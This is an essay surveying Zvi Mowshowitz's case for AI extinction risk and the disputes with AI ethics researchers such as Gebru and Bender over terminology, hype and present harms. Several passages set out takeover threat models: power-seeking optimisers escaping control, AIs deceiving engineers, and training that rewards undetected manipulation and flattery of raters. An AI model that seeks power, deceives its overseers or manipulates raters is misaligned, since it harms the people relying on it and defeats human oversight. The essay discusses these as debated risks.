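# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI ethics and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

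## Mowshowitz, the two camps and the name "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter that has been mostly about AI since 2023. He holds that AI systems more capable than people would, by default, end very badly for humanity and might well kill everyone. "AI notkilleveryoneism" is the awkward name that he and others use for the effort to prevent this. The name distinguishes that effort from AI ethics, a field whose researchers study the harm AI already does through biased decisions, exploited labour, surveillance and the concentration of power. The two groups often argue over which dangers deserve attention and who gets to use the term "AI safety".

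In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, Mowshowitz described how he came to write about AI. About fifteen years earlier, he had read a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and the economist Robin Hanson over "foom", the idea that a machine able to improve itself might far surpass human intelligence almost at once. He thought Yudkowsky was basically right, but the work needed then was hard mathematics, and when he asked whether he should join in, he was told no. He played games competitively, worked as a trader, tried to start a few businesses, and in 2020 began writing about Covid, because he finds out what he thinks by writing. When the pandemic faded, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace his weekly Covid posts, and people said they wanted them. By mid-2023 he was writing more than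 10,000 words a week for readers who want to ignore AI news for six days and miss nothing that matters. Much of it is down to earth. *AI #13*, for instance, notes that a language model will "correct" any departure from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, whether or not the departure is a mistake.

In the interview, Mowshowitz described the language models of 2023 as almost entirely positive and thought most fears about their misuse were overblown. He worries about AI that approaches and then surpasses human ability. Such a system could copy itself, work faster than any person and draw on far more data and memory. People would give it goals, which would tend to involve maximising something, such as money, happiness or dates. Power and resources help achieve any such goal, so a strong optimiser will seek both and will be better than people at getting them. Nobody knows how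 to control what such a system pursues, and he thinks nobody knows what they should tell it to pursue if they could control it. Trial and error, which people usually rely on to solve problems, may fail here because methods that worked on weak systems can stop working just when a system becomes strong enough to do irreparable harm.

He also raises a difficulty that he thinks many people overlook. Even if engineers solve "alignment" in the usual sense, making each AI do as its owner asks, humanity could still lose as AIs that outperform people compete with one another on behalf of whoever runs them. When he guessed how things would go wrong, he put roughly half the blame on failure to solve alignment and half on disaster despite solving it.

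He was less interested in estimating the probability of doom, arguing that very few actions make sense at 10 percent but not at 90 percent. He put himself somewhere in the middle. In a post that spring, he called the probability of human extinction substantial but said he did not share Yudkowsky's confidence in it. He wanted international limits on the size of the largest training runs, though he did not think they were humanity's only real chance.

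### The two camps

Yudkowsky is the central figure among the people who fear AI may kill everyone, whom Mowshowitz calls "the worried". He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* presents the camp's case at its bleakest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky argues that humanity must get such a machine right on the "first critical try", since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He also argues that holding back would not solve the problem, because computer chips are everywhere, knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, and several other groups will be able to build the same thing within a couple of years of the leader. He thinks ordinary science would solve the problem if it had a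 hundred years and unlimited retries. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the argument to a general audience in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading AI laboratories, went into the business because of Yudkowsky's warnings, an effect neither man wanted.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender are the best-known members of the AI ethics camp. In a 2018 study, Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Gebru and Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots". The camp focuses on the harm that AI systems and their owners do to people today, and many of its members regard talk of extinction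 as a distraction from that harm.

The labels "near-term" and "long-term", which commentators often use for the two camps, fit neither well. Bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and many of those worried about AI killing everyone expect serious trouble within a decade. "Ethics" is an awkward label too, since some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI care most about the long-run future.

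### The quarrel over "AI safety"

In the 2023 interview, Mowshowitz complained that his side used to call its concern "AI safety", until other people began using the phrase to mean "don't say bad words", that is, keeping a chatbot from producing offensive text. He said his side now had to find new words. He blamed the AI ethics camp for this and accused its members of pretending to do the same work as his side.

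The blame is probably too narrow, because the worried had been struggling with their vocabulary for years before chatbots became popular. According to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), the researcher Andrew Critch already preferred "existential safety", by which he meant preserving humanity's existence. He kept "existential risk" for extinction itself, whereas Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the term, also counts other disasters as big as extinction. In a discussion on LessWrong, the forum where much of this community argues, one participant recalled that "AI safety" often meant self-driving cars in practice. Another said that the phrase was originally a fairly successful bid for mainstream acceptance, and that dilution and confusion followed. On that account, the worried chose a broad phrase deliberately, and other people then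 used it for their own concerns. The meaning of "alignment" has also changed, since researchers in industry now use it for making a model more knowledgeable or more useful.

It is also doubtful that the specialists ever gave up the phrase. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes the concept people believe they are applying from the one that guides their usage. AI safety researchers tend to believe they mean something broad, roughly the prevention of harm from AI. But they and the organisations that govern AI safety use the term more narrowly, and tend not to count research on algorithmic bias or misinformation as safety, even though it plainly aims to prevent harm. If Mowshowitz's side lost the phrase, it did so in company usage and public argument.

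Mowshowitz's wish to reclaim the word "safety" is also open to a fair objection. If the word covered only the prevention of extinction, a wrongful arrest caused by a face-recognition error would not count as a safety problem, even though the person arrested was harmed.

The word "safe" caused trouble even among people who agreed about what they feared. Soares, who posts as So8res, pointed out in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022) that engineers can already build AI that is "safe" in the sense that it will not destroy the world. He argued that they cannot yet build a system that is both safe and powerful enough to end the period of danger. A name that states the catastrophe, as "AI notkilleveryoneism" does, at least leaves less room for this ambiguity.

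### Where the word came from, and whether it overstates the case

Who coined "notkilleveryoneism" remains unclear. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a dictionary entry built on data from Wiktionary, credits Yudkowsky and gives the year as 2023. That is plausible but second-hand, and no known post by Yudkowsky settles it. The earliest dated use found so far is in a post that MIRI published on 21 March 2023, about a "class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" that its writer thought people were overlooking. The writer explained the word only by adding "alignment" in parentheses, which suggests that readers had seen it before.

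The idea behind the name is older. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky said he no longer cared how anyone made a powerful AI safe, so long as there was good reason to believe "this will not kill literally everyone". He used nearly the same words in a March 2023 article for Time that called for an international ban on large training runs. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes him as writing there that safety in the sense of "not killing literally everyone" could easily take thirty years or more to achieve.

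Mowshowitz wrote a long post about that article and the uproar over it, in which he complained that many people had responded with all the standard "Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism takes". His example was the argument that future AI systems will not be dangerous because AI systems have not been dangerous so far. He uses the word as the ordinary name of a subject on which people can have good or bad opinions. By May the word was the title of a short blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, whose writer was glad that people could at last talk openly about the danger, but said it still felt weird to mention stakes higher than merely killing all humans.

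That last remark relates to a criticism from the blogger nostalgebraist, who objected that people worried about AI killing everyone use plain words without their plain meaning. He argued that everyone alive will die anyway, most of them within a century, with or without AI. He suggested that the "doomers" are really motivated by who or what will own the distant future. *Response to nostalgebraist*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts part of this. It says the worried do care about the long-term future, but they also do not want AIs to murder them, and some of them have children who hope to grow up. People can have more than one reason to want a problem solved, and it is not dishonest to lead with the one that most people share. This seems right, since a campaigner against nuclear war misleads nobody by talking about the deaths before the loss of civilisation.

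A commenter under the same reply raised a more serious objection, that the name may be false as a forecast. The commenter thought it less than 50 percent likely that literally every human would die if misaligned AIs took over, though they saw a substantial chance of a billion deaths or more. The AIs might be at least slightly kind, as humans would probably not exterminate every alien they met, or they might gain something by trade from sparing people. The commenter argued that if killing everyone is not the central expectation, calling the work "notkilleveryoneism" is misleading, like describing opposition to Vladimir Putin as the effort to stop him killing every person in the United States. The commenter added that Yudkowsky and Soares, if pressed, admit that some people might survive.

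The post's author largely conceded. He reworded a sentence about AI killing all humans to describe this as a possibility, said he did not use the term himself, and agreed to watch for places where he wrote "extinction" but meant "takeover".

A better defence of the name would treat it as a goal rather than a forecast. *AGI Ruin* supports this defence. Yudkowsky says there that if there are any survivors at all, "you solved alignment", and that he would accept a useful AGI with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. On this reading, "not killing everyone" is the lowest bar anyone could set, and the complaint is that nobody is on course to clear it. But Yudkowsky also thinks that failure means death for practically everyone, so for him the name is a forecast as well, and the commenter's objection still applies. It applies less strongly to Mowshowitz, who in 2023 described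 the default outcome as the death of every human "or at least" a loss of control over the future so complete that most people would see little or no value in what followed. The name leaves out this second possibility.

### Mowshowitz's map of the debate

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked Mowshowitz for a survey of the field and suggested a range of camps, from people with no worries at all to people who have given up hope. Mowshowitz compared these camps to a European parliament with seventeen parties, most of them on one spectrum and a few off it entirely, and then divided the field differently.

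He put the accelerationists at one end. They want AI built at full speed and often call themselves "e/acc", for effective accelerationism. He said he is effectively one of them about nearly everything else, including fusion power, new medicines and space. His exceptions are general AI and research that could produce engineered plagues. He recalled the atheist's line that believers reject every god but one, and said that accelerationists just don't make the exception. He respects some of them, such as the pseudonymous Twitter writer Roon, who grants that AI could easily get everybody killed but wants to go ahead, aware of the risk, because he sees no alternative. Others argue that if careful developers hold back, China or somebody less careful will get there first, or that researchers can only learn to make advanced AI safe by working close to it. Mowshowitz called these arguments reasonable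 but outweighed. He had much less patience with accelerationists who expect the problems never to appear, since he thought people got through the great problems of the past by noticing and then solving them.

Mowshowitz described a small group, more extreme than the accelerationists, whom he called extinctionists. They think AIs may come to matter more than people, with more complex and interesting thoughts, and that it would be acceptable for humans to die out and leave the world to them. Some of them call it "speciesist" to object. Mowshowitz objected without relying on AIs being worthless, and he allowed that some futures without humans would be better than others, although he rated most of them close to zero. He rejected the demand that he justify wanting his own children and grandchildren to live. He argued that people may prefer their own kind, and that a world in which parents cared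 no more for their own children than for anyone else's would go badly.

Mowshowitz counts a broad range of people as worried. He mentioned Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom people call a doomer although he put the chance of doom at something like 10 or 20 percent, as well as people who put it above 90 or even 99 percent. Mowshowitz sometimes accepts the label "doomer", but he dislikes it, partly because it is an insult. It is also misleading, since it suggests that a person has to expect the end of the world to belong to the group. "10% is worried enough," he said. The worried share the belief that a good outcome will not just happen on its own.

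Mowshowitz called the AI ethics people "a very strange middle ground". In 2023 he thought they put what they call ethics above the survival of humanity, which he saw as the thing that mattered. He said that he shared most of their concerns and welcomed their work, and that they came into conflict only when they called his concern a distraction.

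## Why Gebru, Bender and their allies dismiss extinction risk

The ethicists' case began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper unrelated to extinction. It asked whether language models, programs that learn to predict text, could be too big. BERT, a leading model of 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion. The authors thought institutions were competing to build ever larger models without giving enough thought to the costs or who would bear them.

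"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also described the environmental harm of training language models. It cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear this harm for better English-language models while nobody was building comparable ones in Dhivehi, the language of the islands.

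The size of the training data also caused problems. Even a huge scrape of the web can overrepresent some groups. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering could make the imbalance worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so lost some of what gay and transgender people write for one another. Bender and her co-authors also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They advised researchers to collect only as much text as they had the budget to document.

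The parrot comes from an argument about meaning. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but a model's training text contains only the forms. Readers make sense of a sentence by guessing what its writer believes and intends, and they do this out of habit even when there is no writer. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concludes that a language model strings words together according to probabilities "without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning.

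They still thought the models could do harm. They worried generally that fluent text would enter conversations with nobody responsible for whether it was true. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with posts from imaginary supporters.

Gebru left Google in December 2020 in a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*. MIT Technology Review wrote in a headline that the paper had forced her out. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

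### The pause letter and the reply

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that cited the paper. The letter, which Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Citing the paper made some sense, since its authors had also objected to the race for ever larger models.

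They rejected the letter. Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", told Reuters that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted a view of AI that suited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave it about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

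Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied formally on 31 March in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that "so-called AI" is already hurting people, and that the harm comes from the way companies and individuals use automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which their own paper had raised. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted this passage.

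Goudarzi (2023) reported that two months later, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among them. Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, answered in Scientific American that August that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They called AI's potential to wipe out humanity imagined.

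The replies of 2023 combine arguments about whether AI could kill everyone with arguments about the people who say it could. These arguments are easier to judge separately.

### No mind behind the text

Bender denies that today's systems are on the way to becoming minds that could take over. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry for an Oxford research encyclopedia, Bender (2026) traces the illusion of a mind back to ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would understand how mechanical the program was. But his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversations with it. Bender grants that ChatGPT and its rivals are more complex, but thinks they too only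 manipulate linguistic form, and that users imagine a mind behind the words.

She explains impressive test results in a similar way. Developers who say that a model can "reason", she argues, are extrapolating from its scores on a finite set of questions. Without a theory of how the model gets its answers, they can't rule out that it is only predicting likely words and that the testers are mistaking this for reasoning. She also objects to the term "artificial intelligence", which covers programs that predict protein structures, play chess, match faces and produce text. In her view these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and the shared name wrongly suggests a single thing that can learn anything.

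Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the parrot comparison in 2022 by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender thinks he was trying to defend his claims about ChatGPT by lowering the standard for people. She also sees the tweet as part of an old habit of describing the brain in terms of the latest technology. Earlier writers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery and to a piano, and she sees no reason to think the computer is finally the right comparison.

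Even if Bender is right that the present kind of AI has no access to meaning, that isn't enough to dismiss the risk. Such a system might still plan, write working software or pursue a goal well enough to be dangerous. A chess program, for example, wins games without understanding anything in Bender's sense. She could answer that a chess program does only one thing, but this answer works less well for chatbots, since the same model can translate, write code and answer exam questions.

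The argument therefore depends on what the systems can do, and Bender has made a prediction about that. The website for *The AI Con*, her book with Hanna, quotes her as saying in September 2023 that a machine-learning system cannot learn things that are not in its training data, and that anyone who expects otherwise is "expecting magic". Observers can check this prediction without settling what understanding is.

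### Who answers for the harm

The 2023 statement also said that accountability belongs with the people who build AI systems, and that talk of digital minds shifts it onto the systems themselves. Bender's encyclopedia entry gives a small-scale example. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender writes that software could award contracts if the task were purely mechanical, but that it more likely takes judgment, in which case the officials responsible for judging are shirking their duty.

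She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who explained in 1996 why it is hard to assign blame when computers are involved. Many people have a hand in a system, software makers deny liability in their licences, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the machine because it is the nearest cause. Warnings that AI might turn on humanity encourage people to blame the machine and overlook the company behind it.

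Bender's argument about accountability is sound as a point about blame. A bank that refuses loans unfairly should not be able to blame its software. But the argument does not establish how large the danger is. If a company built a system that killed a great many people, holding the company responsible would not undo the deaths. Someone who fears extinction can accept everything Bender says about accountability and conclude that governments should stop the companies sooner.

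### Extinction as advertising

Bender made the hype argument in a social media thread, writing that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype". She called the idea that text-producing machines are about to become conscious and turn on humanity "unscientific nonsense". She added that the idea makes the product look impressive, since software that could take over the world "must be something amazing". She urged journalists to distrust people who predict doom as much as people who promote AI, and not to be impressed by either.

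A lot of money is at stake. Bender's encyclopedia entry puts global investment in AI at $252.3 billion in 2024, and AI companies' share of American startup funding at 64 percent in the first half of 2025. In her view, chatbots help sell the whole field, because they seem to think and so make it easier for people to believe in other products labelled AI, including some marketed as able to recognise a criminal from a photograph of a face.

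Gebru added a political argument in October 2026, after she won a Right Livelihood Award. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how faulty and unreliable the systems are. She said they lobby to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

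The hype argument is a good reason to be suspicious when a chief executive describes the terrifying power of his own product, but a weaker reason to doubt the same warning from somebody with nothing to sell. It also cannot show that the warning is false, because a company might well profit from talking about a real danger. Bender avoids this difficulty in her thread only because she has already dismissed the danger as nonsense, so the hype argument depends on her first argument about what the systems are.

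### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized the ideas behind the industry. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page dates their acronym to 2023 and spells it out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect people to build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, here meaning the community around Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

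Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many companies treat general AI as an obvious goal. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind this goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Eugenicists ranked people by supposed inborn intelligence and wanted to breed better ones. According to Bender's entry on the argument, believers in the seven TESCREAL ideologies keep this ranking, and hope either to build a machine more intelligent than anyone or to merge people with machines. They also give present suffering little weight compared with a far future containing enormous numbers of simulated people. Gebru and Torres say that the old prejudices survive in the movement, and that its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while they build systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

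The main reply is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did much to found modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but correlation coefficients are still valid. Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym picks out assumptions that people in Silicon Valley often share without noticing. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

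Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who believe AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This is persuasive about extinction, since people can object to dying in the next few decades without caring about trillions of future people. It is less persuasive as a reply to Gebru and Torres, who asked why people are trying to build general AI in the first place. The movement's history may help explain that goal, even if it cannot refute the movement's forecasts.

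Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on history. In their paper's abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they say that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific use, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as "AGI" for safety. They therefore question whether anyone should build one. Yudkowsky could use the same argument, since he also thinks that nobody can safely learn by trial whether a general AI is dangerous.

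### *The AI Con* and after

The camp kept its position as AI companies grew. Bender and Hanna (2025) brought the arguments to a general audience in *The AI Con*, whose subtitle presents it as a guide to fighting the hype. Hanna had already told Business Insider in October 2024 that a masterful AI taking over the world was "bullshit". She expected a dystopia in which employers believe the sales pitch, lay off their staff and rehire them for less pay. A few months earlier, she had told NPR that humanity already faces an existential risk in climate change and that AI is making it worse, a remark also quoted on *The AI Con*'s website.

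In an interview for Cosmic Log's *How to hold the line against AI hype* (2025), Bender and her co-author recommended resistance and pointed to unions that have won the right to know when an employer is using synthetic media and to refuse to work with it. They advise everyone else to practise "strategic refusal", which means saying no when technology companies ask for data or offer machine-made text. They also favour making fun of inflated claims, which they call "ridicule as praxis". Bender said that ridicule gets people into the habit of not accepting such claims. It also helps to explain why the camp so seldom answers the case for extinction risk point by point, since people who regard a claim as a sales pitch will not want to dignify it with a long rebuttal.

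Bender's encyclopedia entry updates the complaints of 2021. Investment in data centres more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to $57 billion. She cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the effort in making a machine-learning product goes into preparing data, much of it done by badly paid people in countries in economic crisis. In November 2026 Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that data centres damage the environment and are not really necessary. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

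### Disagreement inside the camp

One member of the public, unsatisfied with ridicule, offered any ethicist of the DAIR school between $20 and $100 for an "object-level" argument against treating AI that kills everyone as a real and important problem. The argument did not have to be convincing, but remarks about the culture of people worried about extinction, or about how hard it is to predict the future, would not count. The person had already found plenty of those. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell each qualified for the full $100.

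Torres responded by recommending their own book. The person who made the offer understood Torres to believe that extinction risk is real but that the field of AI notkilleveryoneism is broken beyond repair. Another participant in the discussion said that Torres's quarrel was basically with longtermism. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit what Torres has published. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that if technology keeps developing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and says that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, rejects the movement concerned with extinction risk but shares its fear, which Bender calls nonsense.

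Others in the camp leave more room for future dangers without going as far as Torres. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a statement against AI harms that Gebru also signed. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson then cited a policy group she belonged to, whose members agreed that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserve urgent attention.

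## Mowshowitz's objections to those dismissals

Mowshowitz gave his fullest known answer to the ethicists in his 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. His known criticism is of the ethicists as a group, not of particular papers. He names Bender in *AI #15*, a June 2023 newsletter, but he seems to agree with her. He passes on her remark that many people were thinking about enemies and allies when they should have been asking what was true.

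### Fearing weak AI but not strong AI

His main complaint was that the ethicists "imply our problem, and then they just deny it". He imagined someone who says that AI will never fool enough people to take over the world, but that AI misinformation will be a serious problem at next year's election. He thought either belief made some sense alone and that it was very hard to hold both. His argument goes roughly like this:

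1. The AI of 2023 can deceive enough voters to damage an election.
2. People understand this AI and can correct their mistakes as they go.
3. Later systems will be far more capable, so they will deceive people better and be harder to correct.
4. Anyone who fears the AI of 2023 therefore has more reason to fear what comes after it.

Mowshowitz overstated how well people understand the systems. Elsewhere in the interview he worried that language models might be impossible to predict or understand. The overstatement doesn't weaken the argument much, because the argument depends mostly on later systems being stronger.

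The bigger problem is that people can fear election misinformation without thinking AI is very capable. Someone who wants to run ten thousand fake accounts can do the planning himself and needs AI only to produce large amounts of text. An AI that took over the world would have to make its own plans and carry them out while people tried to stop it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), Bender, Gebru and their co-authors warned that applications designed to "believably mimic humans" could do extreme harm. That harm requires only that people believe what they read, and people were already confiding in ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s.

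Many present harms also come from AI that works badly, such as when a face-recognition program picks out the wrong man or translation software turns "good morning" into "attack them". A better program would make fewer of these mistakes, so people who worry about them needn't worry more about stronger AI. Mowshowitz's argument applies only to harms that grow as AI improves, such as persuasion and surveillance.

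He has a point about those. If a program with no mind can fool a voter, its lack of a mind will not prevent it from fooling an engineer or a security guard. Bender and Hanna could answer that a person still has to choose the target. They also seem to doubt that the systems are good at deception. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they laughed at a paper on tests of Google's Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and deception. The tests found no strong evidence of such capabilities, but did find early warning signs. Bender and Hanna may be wrong about where the technology is going, but finding the idea of AI deceivers funny is consistent with dismissing an AI takeover.

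Even if Mowshowitz's argument succeeds, it does not follow that AI would cause human extinction. An AI that deceives people very well might only make its owner rich. To reach that conclusion, he also needs his separate argument that powerful systems will seek resources and control for themselves.

An ethicist could also accuse Mowshowitz of inconsistency, since he expected society to cope with deepfakes but feared what later systems would do. He explained that the best strategy for an AI changes as it gets smarter. A weak system does best by roughly reflecting what people want, because its attempts at deception would fail, but a system that understands people's biases in detail can do better by telling them what they want to hear. *AI #37*, a later issue of his newsletter, explains how training could unintentionally encourage this. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever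 earned high ratings, including any manipulation the raters missed. As models improve, manipulation becomes more effective and harder to notice.

This argument is better than the charge of inconsistency because it gives a reason to expect a new danger. Even an ethicist who had never worried about deepfakes would have to answer it.

*AI #37* also makes the charge of inconsistency against people who want companies to release powerful models for anyone to use and modify. Some of them said that anyone without full access to AI would be left behind and lose their freedoms, and also that none of the models had dangerous capabilities. "You cannot have this both ways," Mowshowitz wrote. The charge is fairer here than against Bender, because these people described the same technology as both enormously powerful and harmless, while Bender thinks both the promises and the threats are exaggerated.

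In the interview, Mowshowitz repeated a metaphor he had heard, partly to show how easily his side could be unfair. A bus is about to go over a cliff, and one of the passengers is worried about being late for work. The passenger will be late, but it is hard to work that out without noticing the cliff. Mowshowitz said the metaphor was "too dismissive and pisses people off for no reason", and that he did not want his side to rely on it. He added that getting to work on time does matter, and that people would have to deal with it once somebody had steered the bus away from the edge.

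The cliff analogy is unfair mainly because it assumes that AI could kill everyone. Bender doesn't see that danger, but she does see companies that underpay their workers and tell everyone how dangerously powerful their AI is.

### Sincerity and profit

Labenz had included "AI safety hype marketers" in his list of camps but doubted that anybody belonged to it. Mowshowitz said, "I'm going to flat out deny the existence of the safety hype." He thought that warning people about extinction made no sense as a sales technique and benefited nobody. He suggested that some accusers assumed other people were chasing money because they were doing so themselves, and that others were so cynical that they couldn't imagine anyone saying something for any other reason.

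Mowshowitz used himself as an example. If he expected AI to create a paradise, he would want to live in it far more than he wanted extra subscribers, so endangering it by spreading fear would be silly. If he expected AI to kill everyone, a few good years for AI companies would not make up for that. He admitted that plenty of people are worried for poor reasons. Some pick up their friends' mood, and others treat a very unlikely scenario as almost certain.

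There is good evidence that many people worried about AI risk are sincere. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz discussed Noah Giansiracusa's claim that effective altruists had taken up AI risk to repair their reputation after the disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and their best-known donor. The statistician Nate Silver replied that this would be "a hell of long con", since the movement had been talking about AI risk for 10 or 20 years. According to the newsletter, only about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI, and all of them would rather have been doing something else, such as earning a lot of money in technology or finance. The signatories of that spring's one-sentence statement on extinction included hundreds of academics and researchers, most of whom had no commercial interest in a chatbot.

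But an executive can sincerely believe that his product might end the world and still profit because saying so impresses investors. He can also ask for safety rules that his company can afford but its smaller rivals can't. Mowshowitz took this possibility seriously in *AI #15*, where he reported a researcher's fear that AI regulation would end up as pure regulatory capture and said he could imagine rules worse than none. So he claimed too much when he told The Cognitive Revolution that safety hype benefited nobody.

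Some of Mowshowitz's opponents do not accuse the companies of lying. According to The Good Robot, a podcast on which Bender and Hanna appeared, the two think that the people hyping AI are "getting high on their own supply", meaning that they believe in the product they profit from selling. Mowshowitz's defence of everyone's honesty does not answer this version of the hype argument.

But this version weakens Bender and Hanna's argument. If the executives believe their own warnings, a wish to advertise no longer explains them, and the dispute is again about what AI can do.

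### What he thinks drives the ethicists

Mowshowitz divided the ethicists into two groups. He thought some opposed AI because they opposed new technology and economic growth in general, collected whatever complaints they could find, and would probably complain about extinction too if they thought it would help stop the technology. The others sincerely cared about present harms and treated anything later as irrelevant. He suspected that many of this second group had never thought about extinction, since they answered questions about it by calling it a distraction. He also wondered whether some of them felt that humanity did not deserve to live if it could not solve problems like bias, but said he did not know.

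This is mostly speculation. He named and quoted nobody, and what is known of the camp's leading figures doesn't fit it well. Gebru went on the podcast Reimagining to discuss how to build "just, useful machine learning tools". Bender gave a medical audience criteria for deciding when machine-written text is appropriate. She and Hanna did argue on The Good Robot that the world might be better without image generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney, but that doesn't imply that they dislike technologies such as vaccines or trains.

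It is also wrong to say that nobody in the camp had thought about extinction. Torres published a history of the subject, *Human Extinction*, in the year of the interview, and appeared with Gebru at an event announced in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Bender and Hanna later devoted a podcast episode to AI 2027, a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. In May 2026 they devoted another to a panel Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI, and Bender called the video of it "a horrifying artifact". They often mock such warnings, but they are familiar with them.

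By his own standards, Mowshowitz should have been more careful about questioning the ethicists' motives. *AI #15* relays the word "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's term for speculating about why people hold a view instead of answering it, and applies it to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had attacked people worried about AI. In the same issue, Mowshowitz said there was a very high bar for accusing somebody of arguing in bad faith, and that only one person had met it in all his newsletters so far. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that a "pretty bad faith faction" of the ethicists, whom he did not name, was using the hype argument to win a debate.

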